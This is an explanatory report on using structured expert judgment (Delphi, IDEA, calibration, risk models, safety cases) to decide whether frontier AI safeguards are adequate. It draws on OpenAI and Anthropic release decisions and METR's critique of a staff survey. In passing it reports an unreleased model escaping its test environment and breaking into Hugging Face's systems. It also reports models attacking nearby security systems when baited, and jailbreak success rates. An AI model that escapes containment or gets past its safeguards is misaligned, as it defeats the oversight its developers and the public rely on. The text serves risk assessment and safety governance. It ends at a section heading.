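# Structured expert judgment for deciding whether AI safeguards are adequate

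## Who judges AI safeguards, and why reviewers disagree

Structured expert judgment is a family of methods for getting probabilities from experts when there is too little data to calculate them. A facilitator asks several experts the same precisely worded questions, tests how well they answer questions of that kind, and combines their answers by a rule fixed in advance. Nuclear engineers have used such methods to estimate how often reactor parts fail, and volcanologists to estimate the chance of an eruption. AI companies have recently begun to face a similar problem. Before a company releases a powerful model, someone has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, but the record of past failures is short, and competent people who look at the same model reach opposite conclusions.

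A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from causing serious harm or helping a person cause it. Some safeguards are part of the model, which developers train to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon. Others operate outside the model. Classifiers are programs that scan what users type and what the model writes, and they can block an exchange. Monitoring systems can halt a model that starts doing something nobody authorised, and access limits reserve the most dangerous capabilities for users the company has vetted. All of these sometimes fail, so a reviewer has to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. Someone then has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

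### The release decision

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example of a developer judging its own safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model that reaches the "High" level in some area of risk needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In early August OpenAI slowed Astra's release because of the model's skill at hacking, and voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra was Critical because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced this in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also judged that the safeguards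 "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The published evidence included OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. In these tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyberattack help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also set very hard hacking exercises and placed bait nearby to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. No formula determines whether these results meet the "sufficiently minimize" standard, so people had to judge.

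At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders contribute at the company's invitation. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its duties under Californian and European law, says OpenAI "may" ask external experts whether its safeguards are sufficient. The company has also begun to admit a few outside researchers as "embedded assessors", on terms that several of their colleagues consider too narrow, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

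In its governance framework, OpenAI puts a number on the harm that concerns it, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but not on how probable such an incident may be before the company holds a model back. It commits to not deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels" and to allowing "appropriate safety margins". It decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some of this wording may change, since OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

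The test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) is whether a developer can make "a strong argument" for safety. For known chemical and biological weapons, for example, the argument must show that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone, although it expects to meet it for these weapons. Anthropic itself plans to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now.

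Internal experts at Anthropic write a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. However, they must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models pose anyway. Outside review is required when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information.

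Both companies leave the decision with their own executives and state the standard in words that call for judgment. Anthropic warns that people may differ widely over what counts as a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. OpenAI wants to move towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as an "aspirational north star". A safety case would make the reasoning easier to inspect, but readers would still have to judge how far to believe each step.

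### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach High for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. The allegation mattered legally because SB 53, a California law in force since January, obliges large AI developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides' positions.

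OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, based on proxy evaluations, which measure something expected to accompany autonomy, "confirmed by internal expert judgments", including those of the Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy.

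The Midas Project was unconvinced. It pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and asked how the company could prove that the newer model lacked the ability to work autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, reread the relevant documents and found them unambiguous. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

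OpenAI had only proxy tests to go on, so its decision depended heavily on those expert judgments, but its statement gave very little information about them. It did not include the number of experts, the question they answered, how sure they were or whether any of them dissented. Even the finding is hard to interpret. An expert who thought there was a 3% chance that the model had long-range autonomy and another who thought 35% could both have agreed that it "did not demonstrate" the ability, yet those estimates have quite different implications for whether to add the safeguards. OpenAI's experts may well have been right, but an outsider cannot tell, and OpenAI could learn how reliable they are only by recording estimates precise enough to check against later events.

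Anthropic faced a similar problem the same month, when it had to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded, partly from a survey of its own staff, that the model had not, but acknowledged that ruling this out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

### Four sources of disagreement

Two reviewers can disagree for at least four reasons about whether AI safeguards are adequate, and the remedy depends on the reason.

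Reviewers may disagree because they have seen different evidence. In the Codex dispute, OpenAI's staff had the company's internal work on the model, while the Midas Project argued from public information. Anthropic's policy covers a similar problem with its Risk Reports. It classes a report as "significantly redacted" when someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company's conclusions. Reviewers who disagree for this reason might agree if they saw the same evidence.

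Reviewers may also make different predictions from the same evidence, such as the 91.5% refusal rate. One reviewer may expect attackers to keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who made twenty attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Another reviewer may expect the failures to cluster around a few tricks that OpenAI will soon patch, and the classifiers to catch most of what remains. Both accept the test result but disagree about what will happen after release, and later events will show whose prediction was closer.

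People with full access to the evidence can also predict badly. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No monitoring was running on the model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

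Reviewers can agree on the evidence and the predictions but still interpret the standard differently. Much of the Codex dispute was about interpretation. If high cyber capability alone triggers the extra safeguards, OpenAI had to apply them regardless of what its experts thought about autonomy. If the trigger is high capability together with autonomy, whether OpenAI had to apply them depends on the experts' opinion. More testing of the model would not show which reading is correct, because that depends on what a sentence in a company document means.

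The remaining reason reviewers disagree is that they tolerate different levels of risk, even when they agree on the facts. Two reviewers might both estimate a 1% chance that a model will contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack in its first year. One would release it because defenders will also use it to find and repair flaws. The other would not, because they think no company has the right to impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

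Anthropic's change of policy raises a question of this sort. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in Version 3 (February 2026), arguing that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while others carry on. Experts could examine the prediction about competitors in that argument. But people who accept the prediction can still disagree about whether a competitor's recklessness makes a developer's own risk more acceptable.

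A yes-or-no vote on adequacy combines how much harm reviewers expect with how much they will tolerate. The vote count doesn't show whether a reviewer who voted "no" expects disaster, or expects very little harm but tolerates even less.

Elicitation, the careful questioning of experts for their estimates, can separate some of these causes of disagreement. If reviewers have seen different evidence, the facilitator can give them all the same file, as far as confidentiality permits, and let them share what they know. If they predict different things, the facilitator can record the predictions as numbers, have the reviewers compare their reasons, and test their skill on questions with known answers. Any disagreement that remains appears in the result as uncertainty, which the decision-maker ought to know about.

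When reviewers disagree about the standard itself, elicitation can only expose the disagreement. Experts can't put a probability on "long-range autonomy" until someone defines it, for example as finishing a week-long software project unaided in at least half of attempts. Reviewers who had different definitions in mind find out at that point, and whoever is responsible for the rule can settle the dispute. Elicitation also can't determine how much risk is acceptable. A panel can estimate that the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, but its expertise doesn't give it the authority to decide whether 1% is too much.

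### What makes expert judgment structured

The methods grew out of military planning and nuclear power. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wanted to know how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. They had no data, so they questioned a small group of experts separately over several rounds, passing information between them without letting them argue face to face. This procedure became known as the Delphi method. Reactor safety studies began using expert estimates in the 1970s because serious accidents were too rare to provide enough data. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft in the Netherlands, began to develop a way of scoring experts on questions whose answers the facilitator already knows and giving more weight to those who score well.

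A probability estimate is a number between 0 and 100% that expresses how likely the expert thinks a definite event is. "The safeguards will probably hold" does not qualify, because "probably" can mean 55% to one person and 90% to another, and "hold" is undefined. "There is a 10% chance that an outside researcher will publish a jailbreak that works on most harmful cyber requests within 90 days of release" comes much closer, if the facilitator also defines "works" and "harmful".

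When experts estimate a quantity rather than the chance of an event, they give quantiles, which are values they think the truth will fall below with a stated probability. A reviewer asked how many jailbreaks the company will confirm in those 90 days might answer 2, 9 and 40 for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. This means the reviewer thinks the number is equally likely to be above or below 9 and has a 90% chance of being between 2 and 40. A colleague who answers 8, 9 and 10 has the same central guess but claims much more certainty.

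Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated expert gives 5% and 95% quantiles for twenty quantities, about eighteen of the true values should fall within those ranges. If only ten do, the expert's ranges are much too narrow. A facilitator needs a set of test questions to measure calibration, because a single answer is almost no evidence of it.

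A pooling rule is a formula for combining several experts' estimates into one, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose three reviewers put the chance of a serious incident at 1%, 4% and 25%, and the company has agreed to tolerate no more than 5%. The average is 10%, which is over the limit, but the median (the middle value) is 4%, which is under it. A company that chose its rule after seeing the estimates could release the model or hold it back as it wished, and still say it had followed the experts.

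## Turning "are the safeguards adequate?" into questions with numerical answers

Reviewers who put the chance of a "serious incident" at 1%, 4% and 25% may be picturing different incidents rather than disagreeing. The one who answered 25% may have been thinking of a stolen customer database, and the one who answered 1% of a regional blackout. Before collecting any numbers, the facilitator has to write the target questions, whose answers are unknown but necessary for the decision.

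"Are the safeguards adequate?" doesn't work as a target question because nothing that happens later can show that a reviewer answered it badly. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a model's safeguards are adequate, the company releases the model, and within six months criminals use it to steal $20 million. The reviewer can reply that by "adequate" she always meant to allow for losses of that size. If nothing goes wrong, a colleague who called the safeguards inadequate can say the company was lucky. The facilitator has no outcome to compare with the 90%, so he can't check how reliable the reviewer's estimate is.

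Safety cases can have the same fault in their main claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a template for arguing that a model is too weak to be much use to hackers. The template's main claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The paper suggests that a developer could instead claim that the probability of misuse causing more than $X billion in damage, or more than Y deaths, is at most Z%. Whoever chooses X, Y and Z then has to specify in numbers what "unacceptable" means.

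### What a target question has to specify

The answer must be something a person can count or check, such as dollars lost, jailbreaks confirmed or hours of work by professional testers. The question should also name who will do the counting, since a company and a government agency may count differently. A question passes what decision analysts call the clarity test if someone who knew every fact about the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "How many jailbreaks will the company have confirmed by 31 March?" passes, but "Will the safeguards hold up?" fails because that person would have to ask what "hold up" meant.

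A question also needs a closing date, because given unlimited time, somebody will almost certainly get past any filter. If the risk is constant, a 5% chance over three months grows to about 19% over a year (1 − 0.95⁴), so two reviewers who agree about the risk can give very different numbers if they have different periods in mind.

The question must define the deployment by specifying the model version, the users, and the safeguards that are actually running. Anthropic used classifiers to block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier,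 according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer who carefully estimated how often those classifiers fail would have been estimating it for the public product, and checking her probability would not have revealed that she was wrong about where the classifiers ran.

Each question also needs to specify the threat, because a filter that defeats an amateur may hardly slow an intelligence service. An estimate for "attackers" in general averages the two, with weights that each reviewer chooses privately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyber threat by its actor, target and method of attack. It classifies actors on a five-point RAND Corporation scale, from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Combining the categories gives 560 possible threats, which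 is far too many to ask about, so the paper drops implausible combinations (amateurs rarely attack well-guarded military systems) and uses scenarios that represent the rest.

Finally, the question has to include a comparison. Forty successful attacks with a model's help are less alarming if 38 of them would have happened anyway. The comparison might be with a world where the attackers have no AI, with the company's previous model, or with the same model without its safeguards, and each gives a different number. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given everyone else's models. The blogger thezvi welcomed this choice in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

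### Rewriting one claim

A company might publish the sentence "Our safeguards prevent criminals from using the model for ransomware attacks." Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

"Criminals" could mean one person or a business with a payroll, so the facilitator might settle on groups of up to twenty people with no state support, attacking companies with fewer than 500 employees. "The model" becomes the version that any paying customer can use, with its refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring all switched on. That leaves out customers with special access and thieves who steal the model itself, who need questions of their own. "Prevent" is harder. No safeguard prevents everything, so the facilitator has to decide what partial failure would look like, and who would see it. Adding dates and comparisons produces something like this:

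- How many different jailbreaks will the company confirm in the 90 days after release that obtain useful help with at least 80 of 100 ransomware requests on a list fixed beforehand?
- How many working hours will a team of three professional testers, hired for the purpose, need to find the first such jailbreak?
- What is the probability that, within a year of release, a court document or a national cybersecurity agency will report that such a group used the model in an attack costing its victim more than $10 million?
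- Of 50 teams with the skills of such a group, how many will break into a specified test network within a week using the safeguarded model, and how many of another 50 will do so with no AI at all?

Reviewers would give quantiles for the counts and the hours, and a single probability for the question about the court document or agency report. Later events or a planned experiment can settle all of these questions.

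These questions are still imperfect. The number of confirmed jailbreaks depends on how hard people look, so the question should mention any reward on offer. Courts and agencies report only some incidents. Barrett and colleagues list the possibility that serious attacks stay undisclosed among their doubts about the cyber template, and a reviewer may reasonably think an attack is much more likely than a report of one. The trial with 100 teams would be expensive, and if the company never runs it, the reviewers' answers will remain opinions, though clearer ones than before.

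The four questions also cover less than the original sentence. For example, a group might use the model to write convincing emails, which no ransomware classifier would catch, and the answers to all four questions could still look good. Questions with answers anyone can check will leave some things out, but the facilitator can reduce this loss by asking reviewers, before they make any estimates, which routes to harm the questions miss.

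### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

The staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much can depend on the wording of a question. The threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. Most of the automated tests for this had become too easy for the model, so the decision rested mainly on the answers of 16 technical staff. The survey concerned a capability rather than a safeguard, but its result helped determine which safeguards the company's policy required, and a survey about a safeguard such as a filter could go wrong in all the same ways.

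Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document released with the model, describes the central question, which was whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools and the surrounding software ("scaffolding"). Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

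Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, for instance that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the company, each of the five either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, thought the model less capable than before. Anthropic reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

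METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this evidence when it reviewed a section of the Risk Report that relied on the survey. Its most serious complaint about the survey's wording, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concerned the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If fifteen respondents chose it, their average estimate could be 1% or 45%, and a company trying to show that a risk is "very low" needs to know which.

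The follow-up is harder to judge. Asking people what they meant is good practice, but Anthropic asked only those whose answers implied more risk. Some of the eleven may have misread the question in the other direction, but nobody went back to them, so any corrections could only lower the result. METR added that staff may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It classed the issue as minor and had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Nearly a third of the respondents needed a conversation to establish what they had been asked, which is a sign that the question was unclear.

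One of the five never gave a direct answer to it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the answer as a no. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated version. The original treated this as a significant error in how Anthropic presented the evidence, and proposed saying that one participant did not answer directly and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to make the correction.

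METR thought it plausible that the form's framing also nudged staff towards understating the model. Anthropic had titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", ASL-4 being the stricter set of protections at stake, and told staff at the top that their answers were a main input on ruling it out or in. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff had considered "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out the word "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

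METR's proposed fixes are easy to make. Anthropic could add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people write any percentage they like. It could also ask more people, say how long each had used the model and with what access, and word the form neutrally. Better answer options won't fix another problem METR raised, which is that its randomised trials with programmers led it to doubt that staff are well calibrated about AI's effect on their own work. The same 16 people's estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and although their jobs differ, it is hard to believe that all of those estimates are accurate.

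A deeper problem with the target was that AI could speed up AI research dangerously without fully automating a junior researcher's job. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. So even perfectly calibrated answers to a perfectly worded question about full automation would have given Anthropic less information than it needed.

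METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on the fact that the public had been using it for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field. Had it been forced to rely on the evidence in the Risk Report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review and did not use it. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.)

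Two months after the Opus survey, Anthropic published a similar survey of 18 staff about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on scaffolding. This time the company held no follow-up conversations, though it suspected they would lower the numbers. It based its decision mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's impression of how the model performed in daily work, and acknowledged that the basis for such a judgment is "inherently difficult to make legible".

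A scoreable version of the question might be "What is the probability that, within three months of release, the model will complete at least ten of these twenty week-long research tasks to a standard that three managers who don't know who did the work would accept from a new researcher?" Everyone would get the same follow-up, and the company would publish the answers given before and after it.

### Splitting the question with a risk model

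Estimating the harm an AI model will cause takes more than a precise estimate of what it can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, and that developers too often treat them as its output. In their sense, a risk model sets out the steps by which a hazard, such as an AI model's skill at hacking, leads to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe each step is.

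For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors to get the expected harm in a year: the number of groups trying, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They split the chance of success into steps that an attacker must complete in order. Each step's probability is the chance of completing it once the earlier steps have succeeded.

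The table applies this to the ransomware example with invented figures. The reviewers estimate every factor three times: for attackers with no AI model, with the model as released, and with the model minus its safeguards.

| | No AI model | Model with safeguards | Model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups trying | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 25% | 40% |
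| Chance of then taking control of it | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then extorting a payment | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Expected damage per year | $30m | $45m | $216m |

On these figures, the safeguards remove about 92% of the harm that the model would otherwise add, but releasing the model still adds $15 million of harm a year. One reviewer could cite the 92% and call the safeguards excellent while another cited the $15 million and called them inadequate, even if they agreed on every estimate. The table also shows that most of the remaining harm comes from attackers getting in more often, so a filter aimed at the extortion stage would achieve little.

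Murray and colleagues ask for ranges instead of single numbers. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer then draws a random value for each factor from distributions fitted to these answers, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The resulting spread of totals supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage will exceed $60 million". Murray and colleagues warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack. Where a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, the method will probably understate the risk, and they recommend modelling such extremes separately. This is a serious limitation for AI safeguards, because people worry most about the rare extremes.

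The experts read a description of a test task and imagine a model that can solve the task more than nine times out of ten, but no harder task that often. The facilitator then asks how likely a criminal group with full access to this model would be to succeed at a given step, such as writing a certain kind of malware. The facilitator repeats the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so that a later model's test score can be converted into a risk estimate without reconvening the experts. These estimates assume full access. To review safeguards, the facilitator would have to ask the question again for a group that can reach the model only through the company's product, with the filters running.

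How finely to split a question is a matter of judgment. Smaller questions are easier to think about, and a reader can check them individually. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This was only one expert, but a wrong figure within a single overall estimate would have been much harder to spot. Splitting also has drawbacks. Completing one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and a list of specific routes into a network will always omit some. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step. They also leave a step whole if there are good data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds, and they exclude steps that an attacker could skip.

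### Splitting the question along a safety case

Unlike a risk model, which follows an attack from beginning to end, a safety case breaks the judgment down into the claims of an argument. The main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on still smaller ones, down to the "leaves", which evidence supports directly. Reviewers can give a probability that each leaf is true, and a formula combines these into a confidence in the claim above.

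Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small piece of the cyber template. Its top claim is that if attackers use the AI system for a new kind of cyberattack, the developer will detect this and take the system offline within seven days. Three leaves support this claim: monitoring detects all new kinds of attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more days, and the developer shuts the system down within one day of finding that the case no longer holds. Each step of the argument also needs a justification, for example that these three stages leave nothing out. There are four justifications, so the piece has seven components in total.

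If the claim requires all seven components to hold, and they are independent, its probability is the product of theirs. Confidence of 90% in each component gives only 48% overall (0.9⁷), and reaching 95% overall requires about 99.3% in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues also used a more cautious formula, which adds up the doubts about each component to get an upper limit on the doubt about the claim. Unlike the product, this limit holds however the components are related. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%, so the confidence required in each component is almost the same.

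These seven components belong to a small fragment of a much larger argument. With fifty components, 95% confidence overall would require about 99.9% confidence in each. Nobody can honestly claim to be 99.9% confident that a company's monitoring will catch every new kind of attack within a day. Barrett and colleagues think even 99.3% would be extremely hard to achieve for any claim in their fragment.

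How bad this is for safety cases depends on the two assumptions, that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them. The components probably aren't independent. One team, on one budget, may run both the monitoring and the shutdown, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. If all seven components were always true or false together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. Some claims also don't need all of their supports. If either of two safeguards is enough to stop an attack, each works 90% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, at least one will work 99% of the time. That benefit disappears if the jailbreak that works on the model also works on the classifier.

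The product formula also penalises thoroughness. A developer who spots another assumption and adds it to the argument multiplies by one more number below 1, and so ends up with less confidence than a rival who missed it. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the overall percentage is hard to trust, but that calculating it helps a developer see which doubts matter most and improve the case.

Confidence in a claim is different from the probability of harm, and reviewers can easily mix them up. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to the record of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right in 19 out of 20 such forecasts. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability. Likewise, 95% confidence that a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" leaves a 5% chance that the claim is wrong, not a 5% chance of catastrophe, and it does not measure how bad the consequences would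 be in that case. A decision-maker needs a risk model to estimate those consequences, and Touzet and colleagues argue that risk models should supply evidence to safety cases and not be replaced by them.

### One direct question or many small ones

Both kinds of splitting depend on experts judging the parts better than the whole. Critics doubt that they do, and suggest instead giving cybersecurity experts a full description of the model and its safeguards and asking how much damage they expect in the coming year.

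Asking experts directly for the total makes most sense when the parts affect each other. In the ransomware table, the number of groups doesn't depend on whether the attacks make money. But criminals who hear that an attack works will copy it, companies that are losing money will improve their defences, and a government might intervene if the damage became large enough. An expert who estimates the total can allow for all of this, at least roughly, while the formula covers only the effects its designer included. Using a formula can also replace the experts' judgment with the facilitator's. If experts agree on every small question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and the facilitator has settled that for them by choosing the formula.

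Risk modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and to agree on. Elicitation studies from the 1980s and 1990s also tended to favour splitting broad questions into narrow ones, though it isn't clear that their results apply to AI. Experts who answer the broad question may each be picturing a different attack, so their numbers look comparable when they aren't. A single total also doesn't show the company which safeguard to strengthen. The modellers accept that their formulas leave out important interactions. They could add terms for these, but experts would then have to estimate those terms too, and might do it badly.

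Murray and colleagues concede part of the critics' case. They note that people judging a small step may each imagine a different way of carrying it out, so combining their answers can produce a total that matches no coherent attack. Misunderstandings can therefore arise at either level of detail. It would help to run a trial in which comparable experts answered questions about the same risk at both levels and someone later checked the results. The modellers have not yet done this, largely because cybersecurity experts' time is expensive.

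Until someone does, a facilitator can ask both ways on a small scale. It makes sense to ask the direct question first, before the reviewers see the risk model, so that its total doesn't influence them. Suppose the model implies that a release will add $15 million of damage a year and the reviewers' median is $200 million. The facilitator should ask the reviewers what they counted that the model leaves out, rather than average the two figures. If they mention criminals copying a successful attack, she can add that to the model. If two of them were thinking of state hackers, she has found a fault in the question.

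## Collecting estimates in rounds with the Delphi and IDEA methods

Seniority is a poor guide to which experts will estimate accurately, and in an ordinary meeting the most confident or powerful person can sway everyone else. Delphi, IDEA and SHELF replace this kind of meeting with procedures in which reviewers answer alone before they learn what anyone else thinks, and then get a chance to reconsider. The procedures differ in how reviewers communicate and in what happens if they still disagree at the end.

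### Choosing the panel

A panel can be quite small. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, a review of Delphi research, recommend 5 to 20 experts. They cite one experiment with panels of 5, 7, 9 and 11 people and another with panels of 3, 7 and 11. The larger panels did not do clearly better in either experiment. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had 58 people in eight groups of five to nine complete a set of forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The average of all 58 people's forecasts was no more accurate than the average of a typical group.

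Averaging cancels only the errors that reviewers don't share. Suppose every reviewer's error has the same variance (a measure of spread), and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. The average of n reviewers then has ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times the variance of a single reviewer. With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers reduce the variance to 39% of one person's, and 58 reviewers reduce it only a little further, to 31%. With a correlation of 0.1, eight reviewers would reduce it to 21%. So once the facilitator has a handful of reviewers, she gains more by looking for people who make different mistakes than by adding people who make similar ones.

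For the ransomware questions, she might look for a professional jailbreaker, an engineer who maintains the classifiers, an investigator who follows ransomware gangs, and someone who has helped small companies recover from attacks. A panel made up entirely of the company's engineers would know the filters best, but would probably share the same blind spots about criminals. (They would also have an interest in the answer, which the decision-maker has to allow for.)

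Facilitators often find candidates by asking people in a field to nominate others, which is a good way to collect names but can miss able people. Participants in the reef study recommended men as experts 85 times and women 37 times. Yet when participants gave ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, the typical woman's ranges did so 81% of the time and the typical man's 61%, although the women's ranges were slightly wider. The researchers don't know how many women work in the field, so they can't say whether the nominations were biased. No peer had nominated the most accurate and best-calibrated people in the study.

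Experts' opinions of one another are highly consistent, which makes those opinions look more trustworthy than they are. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) describes six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The experts rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about their field. In some workshops, most of them were strangers who had heard only a minute or so about each other's careers. Even so, self-ratings and peer ratings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.85), and people with more years of experience generally got higher ratings.

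Peer ratings did not reliably predict accuracy. No correlation between the two was statistically significant in any workshop, before or after discussion. But the workshops had at most 25 people and ten questions each, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected. In four of the six, higher-rated people were somewhat more accurate in the first round, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.4. Status may therefore help a little in predicting accuracy, but not enough to justify relying on the most eminent person available. After discussion, the group's average was about as accurate as that person's estimates, or more accurate, in nearly every workshop.

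The reef study found no useful link between accuracy and either self-rating or years of experience. Specialising in the exact subject may not help much either. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether other scientists could repeat published experiments. They did slightly worse on experiments in their own specialty, with an error score of 0.61 against 0.52, though this difference could be due to chance. They were also more optimistic about their own specialty, giving 63% of those experiments at least a 75% chance of success, compared with 51% of the others. Engineers may well be similarly optimistic about filters they have built.

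Reviewers still need to know the subject. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment in which panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, suggest inviting anyone who can understand the questions. They say the best guide beyond that is how well a person has answered similar questions before. Facilitators rarely have such a record when they choose the panel, but they can create one with seed questions.

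### Asking one person for a range

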